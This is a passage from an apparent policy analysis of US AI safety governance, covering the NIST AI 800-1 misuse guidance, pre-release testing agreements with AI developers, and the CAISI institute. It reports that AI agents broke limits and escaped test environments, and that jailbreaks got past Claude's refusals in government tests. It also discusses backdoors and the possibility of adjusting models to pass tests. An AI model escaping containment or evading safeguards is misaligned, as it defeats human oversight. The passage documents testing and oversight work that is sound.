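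Under the July draft, Company A could have released Model Y, the invented model that can carry out a whole cyberattack from a detailed plan, without further safeguards. OpenAI's framework would have forbidden that. Under the January draft, Company A would first have to identify safeguards for that ability, perhaps identity checks and early access for defenders, and explain why they were enough. Having no safeguards would be harder to justify. If the safeguards were not ready, however, the institute asked the company only to decide whether to modify or delay the release.

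The new practice 2.1 is also closer to Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds, although the institute no longer cited their paper. But the institute still suggested no fixed thresholds that would let outsiders see whether a company had crossed one.

The removed citations are consistent with the institute keeping the developers' ideas and removing only their names. Besides the note on threat profiles, the institute dropped a note that cited six companies' safety policies or updates in connection with monitoring, but it kept the advice on both subjects. NIST's summary of the changes mentions neither removal.

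Other evidence suggests that the institute was not deliberately hiding the companies' influence. The second draft still cited test reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it cited more of OpenAI's work than before, including a study of AI-assisted biological threats. The institute also cut some of NIST's own language, an introductory reference to mapping, measuring, managing and governing risk.

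The institute also added an indirect link to the frameworks. In practice 7.1, it suggested that companies consider aligning their transparency reports with public commitments, including the Seoul commitments, which call for thresholds for intolerable risk. A company that followed this suggestion closely would describe the kind of threshold that the institute had removed from practice 2.1.

The clearest evidence of borrowing in the second draft is a citation in Appendix D. The institute advised companies to consider forecasting how much better a model might perform as users develop new tools for it, and cited Anthropic's 2024 announcement of its updated Responsible Scaling Policy. The citation is evidence of borrowing on that point only, and Anthropic may not have been the only source, since elsewhere in the draft the institute cited academic research and METR, the outside evaluator, on how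 models improve after training.

Practice 2.1 shares a structure with the developers' frameworks but not their wording, and it does not cite them. Matching precautions to hazards is also ordinary risk management, which NIST had taught for years before any company published a framework. The second draft may be closer to the frameworks because NIST took more from them, but NIST could have reached the same practice from its own earlier guidance.

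### What commenters asked for

NIST said that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, and that their comments strengthened the guidelines. Its summary did not attribute any change to a particular organisation. A change that matches an organisation's request may have come from that request, from others who made the same point, or from NIST's existing plans.

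The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM, Meta and others to promote open AI development, made the strongest claim of influence, saying that NIST had adopted many of the recommendations in the group's September 2024 response. The new material on open models is consistent with the group's aims, and NIST's general statement about comments makes some influence plausible, but neither shows that the Alliance caused any particular edit.

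The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, wanted the institute to acknowledge how hard misuse risk is to measure. It also asked for the label "aspirational" where technical guidance did not exist. The institute instead removed that word from its definition of an objective, changing "aspirational outcome" to "target outcome". But it added a footnote saying that some objectives might be difficult to achieve fully with existing science, which concedes much of SIIA's point.

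*Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, praised the draft and asked for improvements. The table compares several requests from the Center, SIIA and MIRI with the revised text.

| Commenter | Request | January 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation | Separate predictable risks from those that depend on context | No such division, but more advice for businesses that adapt or deploy a model |
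| Center for Data Innovation | Address misuse that spreads through systems of several AI agents | Discusses agents that carry out long attacks, but not spread from one agent to another |
| Center for Data Innovation | Include a way to report misuse after release | Keeps July's advice on incident databases and adds other developers as recipients |
| SIIA | Recognise differences between models | Says practices should be proportionate to a model's risks |
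| MIRI | Write separate guidance on accidents and misalignment | Still leaves accidents out of scope |

The industry groups got more flexible language, but the institute kept the structure of seven objectives and nearly all the practices. MIRI's request would have required another document, so its absence from the second draft does not show that the institute rejected it.

Five researchers at GovAI also commented on the first draft. Two of them, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, had written the paper on risk thresholds with Leonie Koessler. This connects them to practice 2.1, but it is not evidence that their comment led the institute to rewrite the practice.

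The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) was more cautious than the AI Alliance about claiming influence. It welcomed several changes "aligned with our earlier feedback", including more detail on timelines across a model's life. On timelines, the institute had added a diagram assigning each objective to stages of development and use, and had asked companies to include timelines and expected resources in their plans. The comment also praised the new guidance for other organisations in the supply chain.

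Three other organisations responded to the second draft in March 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) commented as a civil liberties group, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025) sent its comments on 14 March. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which specialises in biosecurity, submitted *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on the last day for comments. NIST does not appear to have published a third draft, so these comments have had no visible effect on the text.

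### What became of the guidance

NIST seems to have left NIST AI 800-1 unfinished, with no sign by March 2026 that it had issued a final version or formally withdrawn the draft. That month, NIST's guidance page, *Guidelines* (2024), still listed it as a second public draft and invited comments by a deadline that had passed a year earlier. NIST had last updated the page on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked Biden's order. Companies could still follow the draft's advice, but it lacked the standing of a final NIST publication.

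CAISI, the institute's successor, continued the 800 series with a narrower subject. On 30 January 2026, it asked for comments on a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing automated tests for language models, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement does not mention NIST AI 800-1. Appendix C of that earlier document also described automated tests, but this overlap is too little to show that CAISI reused the text.

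CAISI said that NIST AI 800-2 reflected its experience of evaluating frontier models with leading US AI organisations. Developers' testing methods may therefore have influenced it through that joint work, even without a citation to their frameworks. The next publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistical models for evaluations, according to NIST's *New Report*. Both publications concern how to measure a model's performance, and NIST's descriptions don't suggest that either replaces the advice in NIST AI 800-1 on choosing safeguards or delaying a release.

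In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* covered some of the same topics outside the series. It set out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break the limits placed on them during training or testing. NIST's centre, which had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, produced it with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

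The October guidance covers almost exactly what NIST AI 800-1 left out. It applies when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, so it excludes deliberate misuse. It advises developers to shut down the unwanted activity, notify the government, and verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. That last step resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to keep training paused until safeguards were ready. However, NIST, NSA and CISA say they built on existing cybersecurity guidance, including NIST's own, and stopping a compromised system until it is safe to restart is standard cybersecurity practice.

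## Testing before release: the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed it to test some of their models before public release, whereas NIST AI 800-1 only advised developers on testing their own models. The institute and its British counterpart later published test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. The companies still decided whether and when to release the models.

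### What the memoranda allowed

An agency with access to an unreleased model may not be able to evaluate it well, and an agency that evaluates a model and advises on its safeguards may have no power over its release. The table separates these roles and shows which of them NIST announced in August 2024.

| Role | What it involves | August 2024 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Using a model, perhaps with its weights or without its safeguards | Yes, to "major new models" before and after release |
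| Evaluation | Measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards work | Yes, through joint research and testing |
| Advice | Telling the developer about problems and possible fixes | Planned, together with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) |
| Authority over release | Delaying a launch, forbidding it or setting conditions | None announced |

The public knows the agreements mainly through that announcement, because the full texts are unpublished. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven 2024) noted that NIST had not specified a means of enforcement, a consequence for ignoring a test result, or the kind of result that would call for action. NIST also did not explain which models counted as major or how long before launch a company had to provide them.

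OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level". In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, TechRepublic interpreted this as a criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that would have penalised companies for violations. The memoranda were voluntary and carried no such penalties.

The British government had already found that "access" to a model can mean different things. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), British officials then asked for the models' weights, which the companies considered unacceptable. The officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests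 through a chat interface.

That left the British testers working on the companies' own computers, where staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. NIST has not said whether the US agreements included similar protections.

### Outside testing before the agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI had let outsiders, including ARC Evals, test unreleased models well before they signed agreements with the US institute. They had also promised external red-teaming in the White House commitments of July 2023.

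Government testing started more slowly. In spring 2024, the AI Safety Newsletter cited a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the UK AI Safety Institute a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

UK AISI tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared the results with the US institute under a memorandum between the two governments, as MeriTalk reported. The US institute had therefore seen the results of one such test before it signed its own agreements with developers.

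NIST said that evaluations under the agreements would build on Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments. NIST thus cited the commitments explicitly, but it did not credit the developers alone, because the White House had helped produce the commitments. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted that the agreements went further than the commitments by letting the government examine the models.

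Both companies had opened unreleased models to private testers before they did so for the US government, which is better evidence of borrowing. In between, Anthropic had also given one to the British government. At least one person made a similar move. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and then at ARC, was one of the US institute's early appointments, according to Christina Knight, its former senior policy adviser, in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). The institute probably took the practice of pre-release testing from the companies and ARC Evals, with the British government as an intermediary.

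### How the institutes ran their tests

In many of the tests, each model worked as an agent, meaning that it used software tools to complete a task in several steps:

1. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and its tools, with a record of everything it had done so far.
2. The model proposed an action, such as running a command.
3. The software carried out the action in an isolated virtual environment and added the result to the record.

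The cycle continued until the model succeeded or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the US cyber tests. Staff first ran practice tasks and corrected faults in the instructions and tools. Otherwise, a badly formatted command could have looked like a lack of ability.

For cyber tasks, the main measure was Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This is sensible where an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it has not. It also produces much higher scores than a single attempt would. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is:

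1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with its June predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test included all three comparison models.

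US AISI tested Claude on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark about practical research. Claude did worse than human experts at planning the cloning of DNA, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It was about as good as the experts at reading tables and, when it could use software tools, slightly better at analysing DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

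These questions were about ordinary research and did not test knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI wrote that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would better show the model's real effects.

To test the safeguards on the new version of Claude, UK AISI used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, that it had developed against the June version. It applied the jailbreak unchanged to a public set of harmful requests. Claude complied with 77.8% of the requests on the first attempt and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. The jailbreak hardly affected Claude's abilities, with the score on difficult science questions falling only from 60.6% to 60.1%.

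A simple template raised Claude's compliance with harmful agent tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. US AISI used publicly available jailbreaks and also got answers to most of its harmful requests. Both institutes considered these results consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The safeguard results show that refusals would not have kept a determined attacker from using whatever abilities Claude had, but the biology results do not show that those abilities would have been enough to help someone make a weapon.

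### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results 13 days later. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) repeated most of the biology, cyber and software tests but reported none on safeguards. The version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so a jailbreak test would have revealed less about the finished product. This version also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adapted their software to help it recover from errors.

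US AISI had more help this time. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA for the cyber tests and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for the biology tests.

The table gives the main scores from both exercises, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. These scores show what models could do in late 2024, and current models are far more capable.

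| Test | Tasks | Upgraded Claude | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber challenges | 40 | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK cyber challenges, technical non-expert level | Part of a set of 47 | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK cyber challenges, apprentice level | Part of the same set | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US machine-learning engineering | 9 | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK software engineering | Part of 14 groups of tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
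| UK general reasoning | Part of the same 14 groups | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

"Apprentice" here means someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the machine-learning tests, a model had to improve another AI model's quality or speed. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result.

The clearest advance was in the US cyber challenges. The o1 model solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, and three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. But there were only 40 challenges, so each counted for 2.5 percentage points. US AISI estimated the standard error of o1's score at eight points, so o1's ten-point lead was weak evidence that it would also do better on new challenges of the same kind.

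The British apprentice-level scores were even less certain. The upgraded Claude scored 36% in the November report and 46% in the December one, but this could reflect a change as small as from five successes on 14 tasks to six on 13. The institutes also published two scores for o1, 46% in the summary of their report and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's announcement gives 36%.

In biology, o1 was weaker than human experts on four of the five sets of questions and about equal to them on the fifth, which was about tables. When US AISI took o1's most common answer from 20 attempts, it also matched the experts on cloning. US AISI rewrote some sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one, and its scores generally fell. Many of its mistakes were tiny, such as giving a length of 380 when the correct answer was 379.

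The institutes gave similar warnings in both reports. They had limited time and spent much less on each task than a person's labour would have cost, so real users might get more out of the models. They also warned against treating the results as an indication of whether a model was safe or appropriate to release.

### The tests and the companies' frameworks

The institutes' choice of subjects overlapped heavily with the frameworks that were in force when the companies signed the memoranda.

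| Subject | Joint tests | Anthropic's 2023 policy | OpenAI's 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Practical research skills | Part of CBRN misuse | Part of the CBRN category |
| Cyberattacks | Both models | A form of misuse, without its own threshold | A separate category |
| Building AI systems | Both models | No separate threshold | Part of model autonomy |
| Surviving and copying itself | No direct test reported | The autonomy threshold | Part of model autonomy |
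| Persuasion | Not reported | No threshold | A separate category |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Claude only | Expert red-teaming from ASL-3 upwards | Ratings with and without safeguards |

The shared subjects are weak evidence of borrowing, because they had also appeared in the 2023 commitments and in research papers. The testing methods include a clear, though small, case of federal borrowing from a developer. US AISI acknowledged that its scoring of machine-learning tasks was "inspired by but implemented independently from" an evaluation that OpenAI had published. UK AISI adapted just over half of its groups of software and reasoning tasks from METR, the successor to ARC Evals.

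The institutes compared each model mainly with others already on the market. Unlike developers applying their frameworks, they set no thresholds. This approach was closer to the idea of marginal risk in NIST's second draft, which came out a month after the o1 results.

The public record does not show whether the findings changed either release. The institutes gave the companies their initial results before launch. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) notes that the institutes' evaluations are not included. Neither passage describes a change made in response. The companies may have fixed problems privately, but there is no public evidence of a delay or a new safeguard.

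Anthropic's rules help explain why it could go ahead despite the jailbreaks. Its 2023 policy required only models at ASL-3 or above to withstand expert attackers, so the company could release a less dangerous model with weak safeguards. Government testing had a more visible effect later. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes weaknesses that government testers found and the company used to improve its defences.

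### The national security memorandum of October 2024

Two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute was to lead unclassified tests on most subjects, while the Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks and the National Security Agency would develop classified cyber tests.

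Biden set the institute several deadlines:

- **Within 180 days:** seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, and share the results and any suitable precautions with their developers and the national security adviser before deployment.
- **Also within 180 days:** issue guidance on testing models and managing their risks, and develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and writing code.
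- **Within 270 days, and at least once a year after that:** report to the president on its findings, on whether it had thought precautions necessary and on how well they had worked.

The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously and autonomously, or automate the development of other models with the same dangerous abilities. The institute had left autonomy and AI research out of its July 2024 draft on misuse, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had covered both in their frameworks. Biden may have taken these subjects from the companies, but he cited no company, and his 2023 order had already mentioned self-replication.

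The published tests met only part of this request. They did not measure how much a model could help someone develop chemical weapons, although one category of UK AISI's harmful requests to Claude covered chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Anthropic had also released its model before Biden signed the memorandum, so only o1 clearly fell within the 180 days. That period ended in April 2025, three months after Trump took office.

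Biden's memorandum made the two tests "subject to private sector cooperation". If the institute or another agency found that someone could use a model "to harm public safety significantly", the institute was to tell the developer and pass on any recommended precautions. The memorandum gave the institute no authority over releases, so the developer could still release the model without adopting the precautions.

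### Criticism and replies

Haven thought the agreements lacked accountability. A company could ignore a serious problem that the institute found. Voluntary access also gives officials a reason to avoid conflict with the companies whose models they test. TIME reported that British officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access to their models.

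A company can also decline to take part. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to the British institute. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. But The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that Anthropic had provided another model that April and that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so one refusal may not mean the whole arrangement is failing.

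The main reply is that the US institute was never meant to be a regulator. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Knight said its role was to help companies identify risks early. Haven also saw value in building the government's ability to test models before any law required it. This is a good argument for starting with voluntary agreements, since a government that cannot evaluate a model would struggle to decide whether to block it, but a weaker one for relying on them if a test reveals a severe danger and the company disagrees.

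The agreements were also limited to two companies, leaving out Google DeepMind and Meta, among others. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, called them "just the start", and the institute's successor renegotiated them and reached further agreements in 2026.

Secrecy about the terms is harder to defend than secrecy about some results. Haven warned that publishing too much about a test could expose trade secrets or harm national security. That could justify withholding details of a biological test, but it would not obviously justify concealing what notice a company must give before a launch or what it must do with the findings. However, the institutes published far more about these two tests than an ordinary announcement would, including each model's score on each of the 40 US cyber challenges.

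The testers' lack of time limited what they could conclude. After testing o1, UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of the model's abilities. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, had raised a similar concern about the British test in June. It inferred from Anthropic's silence that UK AISI had received only shallow access, and warned that users with more time and better techniques might later find dangerous abilities the testers had missed.

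In response, the institutes planned longer tests after release. These would still be useful for a model run as an online service, because its developer could add safeguards or withdraw it if the tests revealed weaknesses, but much less useful for a model with downloadable weights. Longer testing before release would avoid that problem, but the US institute had no power to postpone a launch and had to work within the time the company allowed.

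## Government testing under a national security mandate, from 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but his administration kept the testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and later signed agreements with three more companies. It also kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it and gave it a mandate built around national security and competition with China. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks remained subjects for testing.

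### The revocation and the review that followed

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Trump administration, 2025), where it was 59th on a list of 78 cancelled presidential actions. His opening explanation concerned diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules. He gave no reason specific to AI, so the text does not show whether he objected to the reporting duty, the passages on discrimination or something else.

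Trump also told the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The review included the October 2024 memorandum on AI, which Trump did not cancel in the January order.

Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). This time he gave reasons, writing that some existing AI policies acted as barriers to American innovation and that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order made it US policy to maintain and extend the country's "global AI dominance" in order to benefit its economy, its security and people generally.

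Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it, so Trump also ordered a review:

1. His advisers on science and technology, AI and crypto, and national security would examine everything agencies had done under Biden's order.
2. With the agencies, they would identify any action that conflicted with the new policy or might be an obstacle to it.
3. Agency heads would suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed, or propose to do so.
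4. Where that took time, agencies would grant whatever exemptions the existing rules permitted.

The reviewers therefore had to judge each action by whether it hindered American dominance in AI rather than whether it reduced a danger. Compulsory reporting was an obvious target, and the proposed rule requiring it did not advance. Voluntary testing was easier to defend because the companies had agreed to it and the institute could not delay their products.

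In July, the administration explained the revocation more directly in the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), writing that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is mainly an objection to regulation that might have followed, since the order itself required reports from frontier developers but no licences. The worry had some basis, because a government that regularly collected red-team results would have been better placed to regulate later, and some supporters of reporting wanted that.

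### Two meanings of safety and security

Neither president defined "safety" or "security" precisely enough to settle which risks each word covers, so readers have to infer the meanings from what each administration told its agencies to do.

The text of Biden's order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, begins with eight principles, the first of which is that AI must be "safe and secure". Under this principle, Biden called for testing before use, resistance to misuse and dangerous modification, and protection against threats involving biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. He also wanted systems to work as intended and developers to behave ethically. Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy had separate principles, but these overlapped with safety. Red-teaming, for instance, included looking for discriminatory outputs. In the order,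 safety meant preventing harm from AI, whatever the cause, and included security.

Trump's officials used "security" more narrowly, to mean protecting the United States from hostile people and states. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce told the renamed institute to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not define "demonstrable", but on an ordinary reading the word fits dangers that a tester can show in a current model better than dangers that depend on what later models might do.

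| Risk | Safety under Biden | Security under Trump in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Help with nuclear or radiological weapons | Included | In the AI Action Plan, but not among the institute's named examples |
| A model evading human control | In the definition of a dual-use foundation model | A research subject in the plan, but not a named subject for testing |
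| Discriminatory outputs | Included | Left out |
| Backdoors in foreign models | Not named in the principles | Included |
| Chinese propaganda and censorship in models | Not named in the principles | Included |
| Users' emotional dependence on chatbots | Not named in the principles | Not named |

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that gives someone access to a system or control over it. Biden's general language about misuse and dangerous modification could have covered backdoors, but he did not single out foreign models as a source of them. His consumer principle also mentioned "other harms from AI", which an agency could have stretched to include emotional dependence.

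The two administrations came closest to opposite positions on bias. Biden was concerned that AI would deepen discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare, while Trump was concerned that developers would build political views into their systems. Trump's administration recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

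Some federal attention to loss of control remained. The plan recommended a research programme on AI control and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, to be led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency with help from the institute. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to rely on in defence work, where lives are at stake. By October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, the institute was also helping to write guidance on containing them.

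### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but did not identify the standards. The institute's guidance on misuse was voluntary and still a draft, so it had not legally limited anyone. The complaint about censorship resembles Ted Cruz's earlier criticism of Biden's order as a plan to control speech.

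Much of the institute's mandate predated its new name. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already made it industry's main contact for voluntary testing and put it in charge of most unclassified evaluations. Lutnick's department kept both roles and still wanted guidelines, best practices and voluntary standards, now mainly for the security of AI systems.

The added tasks concerned other countries. CAISI was to compare American AI with adversaries' AI, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in them. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology. The last task is odd for a testing body, because a finding that American models are dangerous could strengthen the case for the foreign rules CAISI is supposed to oppose.

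Carvao (2025) argued in July that the change of name marked a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasised long-term risk and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness above everything else. This fits Lutnick's language and the new tasks well, but it fits the testing less well because CAISI kept examining American models for the same main dangers. In May 2026, Axios similarly noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that CAISI's evaluations had continued, although people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration.

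### What the AI Action Plan assigned to CAISI

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. The plan consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies, and CAISI appears in many of them. Its assignments included:

- evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
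- evaluating adversaries' models for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence, and comparing their abilities with those of American models;
- studying whether Chinese frontier models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points or censor their answers;
- helping to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects;
- helping American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders;
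- helping to write guidelines for federal agencies that want to test AI systems themselves, and hosting meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.

CAISI also had supporting roles in technical standards for high-security data centres, in plans for responding to AI incidents and in a proposed centre for sharing information about AI security threats.

The administration justified testing American models partly on the grounds of foreign competition. It argued that because the United States led in AI, the risks in American frontier models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. For example, if an American model could find serious flaws in the software that runs a power grid, officials should expect a rival state's model to do the same before long, and they could use the time in between to repair the software.

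That argument gives a government reason to test models even if it trusts every American company. But it holds only if foreign developers follow a similar path and the interval before they catch up is long enough to use. It also leads to different remedies from those in a developer's safety framework. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic was to secure a dangerous model, hold it back or stop training. An official who treats the same model as a preview would focus on preparing everyone else, for instance by fixing vulnerable systems.

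The administration set no capability threshold in the plan and did not say what should happen if CAISI found a severe danger in an American model. It kept the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities, which developers and their outside testers had established before the government adopted it, but not the rules developers had attached to the results. The Biden-era agreements also lacked such rules.

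### The renegotiated and new agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before and after release, and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

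The expansion brought in Google DeepMind, whose absence had been one of the largest gaps in the 2024 arrangement. It gave CAISI no announced power over releases. According to NIST, the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a company could still launch a model unchanged after a worrying result.

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is far more than the two exercises the institute published in 2024. But the total covers assessments both before and after release, and CAISI did not break it down. It is unclear from the total how many models CAISI tested early enough to influence a launch, or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

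According to the announcement, developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses, and it approximates what an attacker could get after stealing the model or defeating its protections. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had promised to test such versions itself, and Anthropic had disregarded refusals when deciding whether a model crossed a threshold. Here a practice did pass from companies' own testing into their work with the government, but that is only moderate evidence of borrowing, because anyone who wanted to measure a model's dangerous abilities would soon ask for a version that did not refuse.

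A model that gives dangerous help when tested without safeguards may still be hard to misuse in its finished form. CAISI would have to attack the finished product to find out, as the British institute did when it jailbroke Claude in 2024.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Such specialists can check a model's answers about weapons against classified information that an outside tester would not have. But the public may learn nothing about the test, including whether it took place.

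CAISI also made agreements with organisations other than frontier developers. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI that federal agencies might buy. A poor evaluation result could matter more under this memorandum than under the voluntary agreements, because the government can decline to buy a model even when it has no power to stop its release.

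### Testing Chinese models

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It later assessed GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. NIST's page for the institute, titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after its latest name, includes the GLM-5.2 assessment in its news.

Unlike the evaluations under the agreements, these do not require the developer's permission, because CAISI can download the models. CAISI can also publish the results without exposing an American company's secrets. But it starts testing only after a model is released, too late to influence the release. The results are useful mainly to businesses and agencies deciding whether to adopt the model, and to officials who want to know how close China is to the United States in AI.

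A single capability test can serve both safety and competition. On the American cyber challenges of December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored ten points more than the best comparison model. An official concerned about misuse could use that gap as a rough estimate of how much more an attacker could do with o1 than with the tools already available. If the comparison model had been Chinese, the same gap would have been an equally uncertain estimate of America's lead.

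Other parts of CAISI's work on foreign models are more clearly about competition. The number of people using a Chinese model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, although it does affect how far any hidden flaw would spread. Testing whether the model repeats party talking points concerns political influence, which the developers' frameworks of 2023 and 2024 mostly did not cover. OpenAI's persuasion category came closest to covering it.

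In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. The list does not explicitly include testing American models for dangerous capabilities, though this could come under secure deployment. The slides are a brief summary, and the 40 evaluations show that CAISI was doing far more testing than they suggest.

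CAISI promotes American AI, so it has an interest in finding that Chinese models are worse. That is a reason to check its comparisons, but not to dismiss them. Other researchers can download an open-weight Chinese model and repeat the tests if CAISI describes its methods well enough, but nobody outside the government and the company can do that for an unreleased American model. If CAISI publishes mostly on Chinese models, the public will also get a lopsided picture of where dangerous capabilities are, even if each report is accurate.

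### A small agency close to the White House

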